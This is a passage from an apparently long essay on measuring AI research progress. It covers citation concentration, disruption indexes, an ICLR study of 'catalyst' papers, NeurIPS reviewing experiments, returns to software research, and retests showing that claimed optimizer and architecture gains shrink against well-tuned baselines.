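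Even if citations measure value, small advances can still contribute much of it when the distribution is skewed. At a coefficient of 0.7, papers outside the top 1% hold 81% of the citations, and papers outside the top 10% hold 43%. Among the papers that Ma and colleagues collected, the top 1% is about 600 papers and the top 10% is about 6,000. Both are far more than the handful of landmarks in the popular story, though contributions are still far from equal. Hanson told AI Impacts that the few most-cited papers in a field make up a relatively small fraction of its citations. That claim is reasonable for the top 1% but harder to defend for the top 10%.

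Hanson also argued that big insights usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths out overall progress. In one of his examples, the best railway locomotives improved in jumps, but the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo was also a jump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

Yudkowsky worried that one team might leap ahead of everyone else, and citations are a particularly poor guide to that risk. A paper collects thousands of citations when other researchers take up its ideas, and by then they are catching up. A company that made a great advance and kept it secret would receive no citations for it.

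## A search for papers that redirected AI research, 2017 to 2025

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Fan Huang (2026) looked for catalysts among 36,113 submissions to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. A catalyst is a paper whose descendants, the later papers that build on it, measurably redirected research. A paper can collect thousands of citations without changing what other researchers work on. ICLR suits this search because its reviewing site, OpenReview, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so Huang could also check whether reviewers had rated the catalysts highly.

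### How the study measured disruption

Huang looked up the submissions by title in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and found 77% of them. Huang then mapped only the citations between papers submitted to ICLR. A program sorted the submissions into 113 topics by the wording of their titles and abstracts, though a third fitted no topic.

The main measure comes from *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025). They designed it because the disruption index can fail when two papers report the same discovery. In 1974, two teams of physicists announced the same new particle in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Later authors cited both papers, which the index counts as evidence that each merely extended the other. As a result, one paper's score fell from 0.80 to −0.64.

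The embedding measure instead gives each paper two vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like directions on a map. A program follows chains of citations backwards from paper to paper, many times over, and learns from them which papers tend to lead to which. A paper's past vector points towards the work it drew on, and its future vector points towards the work that drew on it. The score is

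Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

where

- f is the future vector and p is the past vector
- f · p is the sum of the products of their matching numbers
- |f| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors.

If p is (1, 0) and f is (0.6, 0.8), both lengths are 1 and the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If f is (0, 1), at a right angle to p, the score is 1. The higher the score, the less later researchers relied on the earlier work that the paper drew on. ICLR papers scored between 0.44 and 1.18.

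Huang compared this measure with three others by checking how well each identified the top 2% of papers by citations. Each measure's result is the chance that a random paper from that top 2% scores higher than a random paper from the rest, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | What it uses | Share of submissions scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding measure | Chains of citations, with their direction | 62% | 0.83 |
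| Disruption index | Direct citations | 35% | 0.60 |
| node2vec, an older embedding method | Chains of citations, without their direction | 18% | 0.49 |
| Language model's rating | Title and abstract | 100% | 0.42 |

The test is not fully independent, because the embedding measure was trained on the same citations that defined the top 2%, the 739 papers with at least 33 citations from other ICLR papers. A paper can also be cited often without redirecting research. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through SDEs* is a prize-winning 2021 paper on image generation that Huang calls field-shaping. It ranked in the bottom 27% on the embedding measure because later authors stayed close to the work it had built on.

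Scores for individual papers are also unreliable. When Huang reran the measure with fewer citation chains, the result fell to between 0.59 and 0.76, depending on the set-up. In one set of reruns, the rankings correlated slightly negatively with the original ranking (−0.10 to −0.18), so a paper near the top in one run could easily be near the bottom in another. Huang attributes this to the order in which the program processed the chains, and relies only on overall patterns.

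Sparse data may be part of the problem. The measure scored 22,302 papers, but only 12,831 submissions were cited by another ICLR paper, so at least 9,471 of the scored papers had no citations in the network. When Kim, Kojaku and Ahn tested the measure on other sciences, they left out papers with fewer than five citations.

### What counted as a catalyst

Huang defined five types of catalyst, and a paper could belong to more than one.

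| Type | Rule | Papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Topic initiator | The topic's average share of submissions over the next three years is at least double its average over the previous two | 3,063 (8.5%) |
| Topic bridge | The topic is in the top 10% for citations to and from other topics, and the paper's descendants reach at least two topics within two years | 3,539 (9.8%) |
| Within-topic redirector | The average content of the topic's papers shifts from the previous year by more than is typical for that topic | 2,562 (7.1%) |
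| Recognition-misaligned | The paper is in the top 10% on the embedding measure, but reviewers gave it low or sharply divided scores | 1,119 (3.1%) |
| Simultaneous | Two papers from the same year, by different authors, have very similar future vectors and share many citing papers, but do not cite each other | One confirmed pair on the same topic |

The first four types together include 8,015 papers, or 22% of all submissions. This doesn't mean that thousands of papers each redirected the field, because the rule for topic initiators is based only on a paper's topic and year. If a topic's share triples after 2020, every 2020 paper on that topic counts as an initiator, whether it opened up the subject or was a small variation on earlier work. The formula for within-topic redirectors has the same flaw.

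Huang reports that initiators' topics grew 5.91-fold on average, while the topics of comparison papers from the same years shrank to 0.78 of their earlier share, a ratio of 7.55. But papers could count as initiators only if their topic had doubled, and the comparison papers came from topics that had not. Even if every initiator's topic had only just qualified, the ratio would have been about 2.6 (2 / 0.78). With a wider comparison group, Huang's ratio fell to about 3.

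Huang also matched initiators with papers that had similar citation counts and acceptance decisions, and the ratio fell only to 6.31. Popularity alone is therefore less likely to explain the ratio, but the main problem remains, because Huang chose the initiators by what happened to their topics afterwards.

For topic bridges, Huang reports that citations between their topic and others grew 11.52-fold. That figure is an average of separate growth rates, so a few extreme cases can raise it a great deal. The median was 4.36-fold, and the average number of citations rose 3.5-fold, from 242 to 849 a year. Submissions to ICLR were also growing quickly. For a paper from 2019, they averaged about 750 a year over the previous two years and about 3,010 over the next three, a 4-fold increase. Citations between topics would therefore have risen a good deal even if no paper had bridged topics.

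The network also leaves out everything published outside ICLR. Huang opens with four contributions that reshaped AI: word2vec (a way of representing words as vectors), the transformer, large-scale pre-training, and training from human feedback. None of the papers cited for them was an ICLR submission from these years. The transformer paper, for example, appeared at NeurIPS. If it led many ICLR authors to a new topic, Huang's method would credit the shift to the ICLR papers already on that topic.

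The network behind the disruption scores also leaves out citations from papers outside it. In that network, 33 citations were enough to put a paper in the top 2%. For a separate analysis, Huang collected citations from other venues to 7,332 ICLR papers and found an average of about 108 each within three years.

### Simultaneous discoveries

The search for simultaneous discoveries began with 483,809 pairs of papers that had similar future vectors. Most of the similarity came from papers with hardly any citations. After Huang removed pairs with shared authors, papers with fewer than three ICLR citations and papers without a topic, 162 pairs remained. Only four pairs shared a topic, and Huang confirmed one. The two papers in that pair hardly look like the same discovery, since one is about learning which lengths matter when a robot fits objects together and the other is a set of tests for robot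 hands.

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, which would make landmark AI papers harder to replace. But the two counts are not comparable. In physics, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn checked 80 highly cited papers by hand and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which Huang's rules exclude. Huang also excluded pairs that cite each other, a rule that would have ruled out the two 1974 physics papers.

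The count would also miss a rival who published at another conference. Huang suggests that preprints, drafts that researchers post online before publication, may turn parallel discoveries into sequential ones, because the second group sees the first group's draft and cites it. If so, the low count would partly reflect how quickly AI researchers share their work, and would be weak evidence of whether someone else could have made the discovery.

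### Whether reviewers recognise important papers

In the data from Feilian Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026), papers' average reviewer scores had almost no correlation with their later disruptiveness (−0.003). Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the top 10% for disruptiveness (10.3% compared with 9.5%). The rejected group includes papers that their authors had withdrawn, and the full dataset contains 7,474 of these.

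This is weak evidence against reviewers, because a measure that cannot reproduce its own rankings would show little relation to reviewers' scores even if the reviewers were excellent. Fan Huang also found that reviewers greatly underrated the recognition-misaligned papers, but that type was defined partly by low or divided scores.

Experiments at NeurIPS provide better evidence. In 2014 the conference's programme chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (25.9%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

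Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random. Many of these were borderline cases, and disagreement fell to 16.0% when near misses counted as agreement. The committees had more trouble agreeing on the best work. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both, compared with about one if the choices had been random.

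Two committees could agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect.

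*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 1,000 AI papers that a conference first rejected and another venue later published. The 100 most-cited papers averaged 214 citations and the 100 least-cited averaged six, but their review scores averaged 5.32 and 5.06 out of 10. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.49 between scores and citations in this group, which is hard to reconcile with such close averages.

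### Whether volume buys attempts

If nobody can tell in advance which projects will produce landmark papers, a field may need many projects to get a few. Suppose one project in 1,000 produces a landmark. A field that runs 100 projects then has about a 10% chance of getting at least one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 projects and 95% with 3,000. Progress could therefore depend on both a few papers and the volume of research, because running more projects makes those papers more likely.

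How much the extra attempts are worth depends on how unequal the results are. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats ideas as random draws and proves a theorem that links the best result to the number of draws and to how common extreme results are. Two simple cases illustrate the difference:

- **Extreme results are rare.** If the value of a paper follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of 1,000 papers is worth about 7.5 on average and the best of 10,000 about 9.8. Ten times as many papers make the best one only 31% better.
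- **Extreme results are more common.** If papers worth at least twice as much are always a quarter as common, ten times as many papers make the best one about 3.2 times as good.

Both cases assume that the added attempts are as good as the existing ones. If a field grows by taking on weaker projects, or many near-copies of the same project, it gains fewer real attempts than the number of papers suggests.

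The main objection is that the NeurIPS results show a fault in reviewing, not a need for volume. Reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound, original and clear, not how influential it will be. When the 2014 reviewers answered a separate question about potential impact, their answers correlated with accepted papers' citations, but only at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to judge and to use. Fan Huang also declines to conclude that peer review has failed, since conferences select for rigour and immediate contribution.

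Authors seem to know something about their papers' likely influence that reviewers miss. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the 2023 ICML conference, another leading machine learning venue, to rank them. Over the following 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice but had a review score of only 5 out of 10.

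Choosing projects better can make up for funding fewer of them. Suppose ten of 5,000 possible projects would produce landmark papers, and a funder can afford 1,000 projects. A random choice would include two of the ten on average. A method that made each of the ten twice as likely to be chosen would include four on average, as many as funding 2,000 projects at random.

Authors' rankings still don't reliably identify landmark papers. Only about 4% of the papers that authors ranked first received more than 100 citations. Most authors ranked just a few papers, so chance would have put many of the 22 in first place, and five of them were ranked last by at least one author. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors at NeurIPS 2021 disagreed about a third of the time when ranking their joint papers.

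These rankings also came after the research was finished. They could help a conference decide which papers to promote but could not have spared anyone the work on the others. To reduce the number of attempts, someone has to predict which ideas will succeed before running the experiments.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed people and AI systems pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair would do better on standard benchmarks. Panels of five experts in language processing chose correctly for 48.9% of 45 pairs, about as often as a coin toss would. A language model that Wen and colleagues trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs chose correctly for 64.4% of the same pairs, and for 77% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs from several areas of AI. A result that experts fail to predict may therefore still be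 predictable. But choosing the better of two methods is much easier than finding the one idea in 1,000 that will redirect a field, and a landmark paper may matter for reasons that no existing benchmark measures.

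## Whether more papers bring more progress

More papers help a field only if its researchers notice the good ones. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this gets harder as a field grows, so publishing many more papers can slow progress. They analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in the Web of Science database, which sorts research into 241 subjects. AI was one of the ten largest, excluding multidisciplinary subjects.

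Chu and Evans think overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know. They are less likely to accept, read or cite a paper that fits nothing familiar. Authors therefore present their work as an extension of famous papers, which adds to those papers' citations.

New ideas also compete for attention, which Chu and Evans compare to sand falling on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, each slide finishes before the next grain lands, and a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. In a crowded field, readers may likewise leave a promising idea for a newer one before most researchers have heard of the first.

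### Citations in large fields

Citations became more concentrated as fields grew. In electrical engineering, the share that went to the most-cited papers rose steadily:

| Papers published in the year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% | Share to the top 1% | Share to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

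The largest fields had Gini coefficients of around 0.5. In the simulation by Kim, Adolph and colleagues, growth alone lowered the coefficient, so growth probably doesn't explain the rise.

The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers and correlated the ranking with the next year's, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Some of this difference would appear even if researchers in small and large fields behaved the same way. If the fiftieth paper on a small field's list gains ten citations in a year, two or three more by chance could move it up many places, but chance would hardly affect the rank of a paper in a large field that gains 1,000.

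The differences within large fields are harder to attribute to chance. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received, on average, as many citations one year as the year before. Papers just below them received about 17% fewer citations each year, and those from the fifth percentile down received closer to 25% fewer.

A new paper was less likely to ever reach the top 0.1% when more papers were published in the same year, but the few that did reach it got there faster. For papers from 1980, this typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans infer that new work in large fields no longer becomes famous gradually through readers finding it in other papers' reference lists. But a quick rise could also mean that researchers in large fields recognise useful work sooner.

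Papers in larger fields scored lower on the disruption index too. The share scoring above zero was 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in those with 10,000 and 13% in those with 100,000. Highly disruptive papers, meaning the top 5% across all fields, made up 8.8%, 3.6% and 0.6%, or about 88, 360 and 600 papers a year. A field with 100 times as many papers therefore had about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. On these figures, extra papers still bring extra disruption, but each one adds much less as the field grows.

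### Field size or the passage of time

Chu and Evans admit that they cannot fully separate the effects of a field's size from those of its age, because fields get older as they grow. A young field might try many directions, settle on a few productive ideas and grow because those ideas work. In that case, a stable set of famous papers would be a cause of the field's growth rather than a result of it.

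*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, by Chu and Evans, compares years within the same subject to separate the effect of more papers from that of a field's age. The correlation between one year's top 50 papers and the next year's rose by 0.09 for each tenfold increase in papers, about as much as it rose with 15 years of ageing. Without adjusting for age and lasting differences between fields, it rose by about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so much of the original pattern seems to come from those two factors.

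They also tracked individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1% of papers. Across the whole field, the top 1%'s share of citations rose by about eight points as output grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, so changes in individual authors' habits might account for roughly a quarter of the rise. The field's size when an author first published mattered much less than its current size, which suggests that experienced researchers also turn to famous papers when there is too much to read.

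Chu and Evans favor having universities reward fewer, deeper papers and leading journals give more space to work that does not build on the usual sources. They do not recommend a limit on the number of papers, warning that authors might respond by dropping their riskiest work first.

### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

The best-known evidence of a wider decline comes from *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), in which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. Average disruption scores fell for both. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total grew, so their share fell.

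*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the trend, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write it, so it is not a neutral source. Many of the studies use the same few databases and versions of the same index, so they would share any flaws in these. Studies that don't use citations are a better check. One, by Donald Bowen and colleagues, analysed the wording of American patents and found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Other studies on the list cover Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, which have little bearing on research.

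In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues objected that missing reference lists had created the decline. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite them, so n_b and n_k are both zero. Any such paper with at least one citation then scores n_f / n_f = 1, the highest possible. Suppose papers with complete records always average 0.02, but the database lacks reference lists for 10% of papers from 1945 and 1% of those from 2010. The overall average would fall from 0.118 to 0.030 without any change in the research.

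Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied by removing every paper without references from the database that Holst and colleagues used. Average disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied Holst and colleagues' statistical model to their own data, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

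Park and colleagues also criticised the data behind Holst and colleagues' objection. Holst and colleagues had checked 100 papers that their database recorded as having no references, and found that 93 did cite earlier work. Park and colleagues found 48 of the 100 in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45. Holst and colleagues' sample also contained 456 *For Dummies* guides and at least 2.8 million editorials, letters and similar items, which rarely cite anything. Missing reference lists can inflate old papers' scores, but they don't seem to explain the whole decline.

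Growing citation counts are a harder problem, because scores tend to fall as more papers are published and reference lists get longer. Alexander Petersen and colleagues reproduced the decline in a computer model of this process. In 2025 they reported that the trend among 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 was "at the level of noise" once they controlled for such changes.

Wu and colleagues answer that this period came after the steepest part of the decline. They add that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. But if most of the decline happened before 1990, the decline is less relevant to AI, because most AI papers were published after that.

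Another test uses randomised citation networks, which keep each paper's number of references and citations but shuffle the links. Holst and colleagues noted that average scores fall in these networks too. Park and colleagues replied that a similar trend should be expected because the shuffling preserves n_k. When they dropped n_k from the formula, scores fell in the real network and stayed flat in the randomised ones. The flat trend is weak evidence, because without n_k almost every paper in a randomised network scores close to 1, however long its reference list. Their better evidence is a regression that controlled for each paper's score in the randomised networks and still found a significant decline.

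Wu and colleagues also argue that an error in the index would affect every field alike, but disruptiveness has risen in a few, such as fetal surgery. This argument is suggestive at most, because reference lists and numbers of papers grow at different rates in different fields.

### Disruptiveness in AI

Wu and colleagues give AI as one of the exceptions. They cite *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Xuli Tang, Li and Yi, 2024), a study of 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019. According to Wu and colleagues, the papers' average disruptiveness fell until 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over the field.

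There is some reason to doubt that disruptiveness rose. Wu and colleagues quote the phrase "startling upward trends" and add "disruptiveness" in brackets as its subject. In the abstract by Xuli Tang and colleagues, the phrase describes the growing variety of institutions that work together on AI papers. The abstract mentions no rise in disruptiveness, and reports that papers from more varied institutions were 1.75% less disruptive. Wu and colleagues may have applied the phrase to the wrong quantity, though both may have risen.

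Kun Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Disruptive content, cross agglomeration interaction, and agglomeration replacement*, studied about 665,000 papers by AI researchers from 1961 to 2023. They measured disruptiveness with an index based on the papers' content instead of their citations. According to Wu and colleagues, disruptiveness kept falling, and researchers who started their careers earlier tended to score higher.

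If both trends are real, they may differ because the indexes measure different things. A citation index rises when later authors stop citing a paper's predecessors, which AI researchers had reason to do once deep learning made many older methods irrelevant to their work. A text index measures how far a paper's content departs from earlier work, and it could fall over the same period if thousands of authors were writing about similar neural networks.

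The samples differ too. The citation study ends in 2019, so it misses the years when large language models came to dominate the field, and its newest papers had little time to collect citations. It also reports disruptiveness as a percentile, which can rise when other papers' scores fall. The text study follows researchers whose papers appear in Scopus, a different database from the one Xuli Tang and colleagues used. Those researchers' work may not be typical of all AI papers.

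Other evidence does not settle whether AI's growth has made its research more or less disruptive. Wu and colleagues list a 2023 thesis by B. H. P. Van Zutphen, which found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive in the years up to 2020, and a 2026 study by Likun Cao and Xintong Cai, which found a decline over two decades in nearly every category of AI patent. Fan Huang found no steady decline at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, but used a measure that ranked papers inconsistently.

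### Returns to research effort

Economists study the question by measuring research productivity, the amount of progress per unit of research effort, rather than citations. Suppose 100 researchers once improved a technology by 30% a year, and it now takes 1,000 to do the same. The technology is improving at the same rate, but research productivity has fallen by 90%. Chu and Evans cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, as evidence that similar scientific gains now take far more effort and money. Extra research can still add to progress when productivity falls. In this example, going back to 100 researchers would slow the technology's improvement.

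For AI, the usual measure is the returns to software research, where software means training methods and data. Epoch AI's essay on AI progress defines it by what happens when the total research effort to date doubles. In general,

E₂ / E₁ = (R₂ / R₁)^r

where

- E₁ and E₂ are the efficiency of training before and after, so doubling E halves the compute needed for a given capability
- R₁ and R₂ are the cumulative research effort before and after
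- r is the returns to research.

Take a field that has used 10,000 researcher-years so far and now employs 1,000 researchers. It will double its cumulative effort in ten years. The result depends on r:

| Returns (r) | Efficiency gain from doubling the effort | Compute for a task that used to need 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 71 units |
| 1 | 2-fold | 50 units |
| 2 | 4-fold | 25 units |

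With another 1,000 researchers from the start, the field would reach the same point in five years instead of ten. But the next doubling would take 20,000 researcher-years, or ten years even with the larger workforce. The field has to keep expanding to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. Research productivity in the economists' sense therefore falls over time, even when r is well above 1.

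Current estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. This threshold matters in the debate about whether AI systems could take over AI research. If r is above 1, each improvement in the systems would speed up the next, at least in simple models that leave out limits on computing power.

Epoch AI's essay gives one reason to think the estimates are too low and another to think they are too high. They may be too low because they assume that training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, while the essay's best guess is about 10-fold, with a plausible range from 2-fold to 50-fold. If cumulative effort doubled every year, r would be log(3) / log(2), or about 1.6, with a 3-fold improvement and about 3.3 with a 10-fold improvement. The faster rate therefore roughly doubles the estimate, although the essay describes the increase as several-fold.

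On the other hand, some of the efficiency gain may come from using existing methods in larger training runs. A calculation that ignores this treats gains from extra computing power as the result of research. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, since many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Doubling the number of researchers without giving them more machines could yield much less than the table suggests.

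Even a precise value of r would not show how many papers matter. A field could double its efficiency through one large idea or 100 small ones, and r would be the same. Also, r measures effort rather than papers, and much AI research takes place in companies that publish only part of what they learn.

### Why famous papers can stay the same while AI improves

A paper can stay at the top of a field's citation list because it is useful for further work. Chu and Evans give the example of a 1976 paper on measuring small quantities of protein, which has been the most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982. They accept that nobody could seriously call the field stagnant over that period. Its researchers kept making discoveries while citing the same method.

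AI researchers can likewise keep citing the transformer paper while they improve the data, the training and many details of the design. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. Both are transformers trained with about the same amount of compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year. Some of that may come from training newer models on text written by larger ones, and the comparison usually leaves out the larger models' compute. Still, capability rose a great deal while the transformer paper remained the most famous one.

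Citation lists also tend to miss small improvements, even when there are many of them. If 1,000 papers each make training slightly cheaper, they might all fall well short of the 50 most cited.

Chu and Evans's remaining worry is that a field may miss better ideas because researchers concentrate on established ones. Rapid gains do not rule this out, because efficiency figures compare current systems with earlier ones, not with those that researchers might have built if more of them had tried other ideas.

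## What happens when published improvements are retested

Small improvements can add up to a lot of progress, but only if they work outside the papers that introduced them. Researchers can check this by reimplementing published methods and comparing them under the same conditions.

### Optimizers for language models

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's internal numbers, called parameters, at each step of training. Most developers of language models have long used one called AdamW, although many researchers have claimed that newer optimizers train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

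Every optimizer has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Wen and colleagues tuned all 11 optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger runs, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. Tuning every optimizer this way would have taken too much compute for models with 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings from the smaller models. To check the predictions, they tuned AdamW fully at that size and found that the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

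Speedup here means the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2-fold | About 1.3- to 1.4-fold | About 1.1-fold |
| Soap | 1.4-fold | About 1.3- to 1.4-fold | About 1.1-fold |
| MARS | 2-fold | Under 1.2-fold (average for similar optimizers) | Not tested |
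| Cautious AdamW | 2-fold | Under 1.2-fold (average for similar optimizers) | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2-fold | No significant speedup | Not tested |

A 1.1-fold gain is about 14% of a 2-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The 1.1-fold gain did not carry over to benchmarks. The 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on the most data averaged 67.0% on ten tests with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

### How a weak baseline exaggerates a gain

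Much of the gap between the claimed and measured speedups came from the baseline, the older method used for comparison. Several of the earlier papers ran AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Soap's developers tuned AdamW separately for their comparison, and their claim came closest to the measured result.

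Suppose AdamW needs 100 units of compute with poor settings and 50 with good ones, while a new optimizer needs 45. The new optimizer looks 2.2 times as fast when compared with the poorly tuned AdamW (100 / 45), but its real advantage is being 1.1 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW (50 / 45).

This can happen without any dishonesty. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) point out that researchers almost unavoidably tune a new method more, because they run it many times while developing it. The extra attempts can make the new method look better even if the two are equally good. Suppose the loss for each method is normally distributed across settings, with a mean of 3.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest loss in five attempts with the old method will average about 3.24, and the lowest in 50 attempts with the new one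 about 3.19.

That difference looks small, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with compute that it corresponds to a large apparent speedup:

k = (L_old / L_new)^(1/α)

where

- k is the apparent speedup
- L_old and L_new are the losses of the old and new methods
- α is the rate at which loss falls as compute grows.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report estimates of α as low as 0.05 in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. At that value, the extra attempts alone would make the new method look about 1.4 times as fast.

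Weak baselines are common in other parts of machine learning. In research on networks that process graphs, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers it analysed included a result for an older method that was significantly worse than one already on record. Such a result makes the new method look better, though one alone doesn't invalidate a paper. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes a system that built simple models for 36 prediction tasks from scientific journals. On 12 of the tasks, the simple model did at least as well as the published deep learning method.

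*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers a family of methods for balancing datasets in which some categories are rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a new method, 68 ranked it best overall. The exception was the only study whose authors had registered their plan in advance. A method that led in one study ranked below the new proposal in every later study that included it. This pattern could come from steady progress, or from authors always tuning their own method more than the methods they compare it with.

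A high rank in a retest may not show that the named method works. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) timed 13 optimizer entries on nine training tasks, including translation and speech recognition. Second place went to an AdEMAMix entry, which adds a longer memory of earlier training steps to AdamW. The entry phased in this memory over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were expected to last only 8,000 to 113,000, so the memory had almost no effect and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry that did use the longer memory came twelfth.

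### Retests of network designs

Before the transformer, researchers proposed many changes to the LSTM. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues compared the standard version with eight variants in speech recognition, handwriting recognition and music modelling. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each design on each task. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time, and no variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM.

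Six of the eight variants only left out a component, so the study was mostly an ablation and not a test of claimed improvements. But it did test two components that researchers had added to the original LSTM. Performance fell on all three tasks without the forget gate, which lets the network clear its memory. Removing the peephole connections, which let the memory influence the gates, made no significant difference.

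Melis and colleagues tested newer designs against the LSTM more directly. They used an automatic tuner to choose settings for the LSTM, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design that a computer search had found. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are the results for models with 24 to 28 million parameters on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text:

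| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM went from last to first. It also did best on a second text collection, and the three designs had similar scores on a third. But the tuned LSTM depended on other recent research. Without variational dropout, a published technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, its perplexity worsened from 58.3 to 64.5.

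Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested more than 40 changes to the transformer. They used a model with 223 million parameters and kept the settings the same for nearly every version. Most changes did not meaningfully help. The standard model finished its initial training with a loss of 1.838, and some of the clearest improvements were:

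- **SwiGLU and GeGLU**, which change a small calculation inside each layer, lowered the loss to 1.789 and 1.792 at almost no cost in speed.
- **RMS norm**, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, lowered it to 1.821 and made training about 5% faster.
- **Mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer**, which have many more parameters but use only some of them at a time, lowered it to 1.785 and 1.758.

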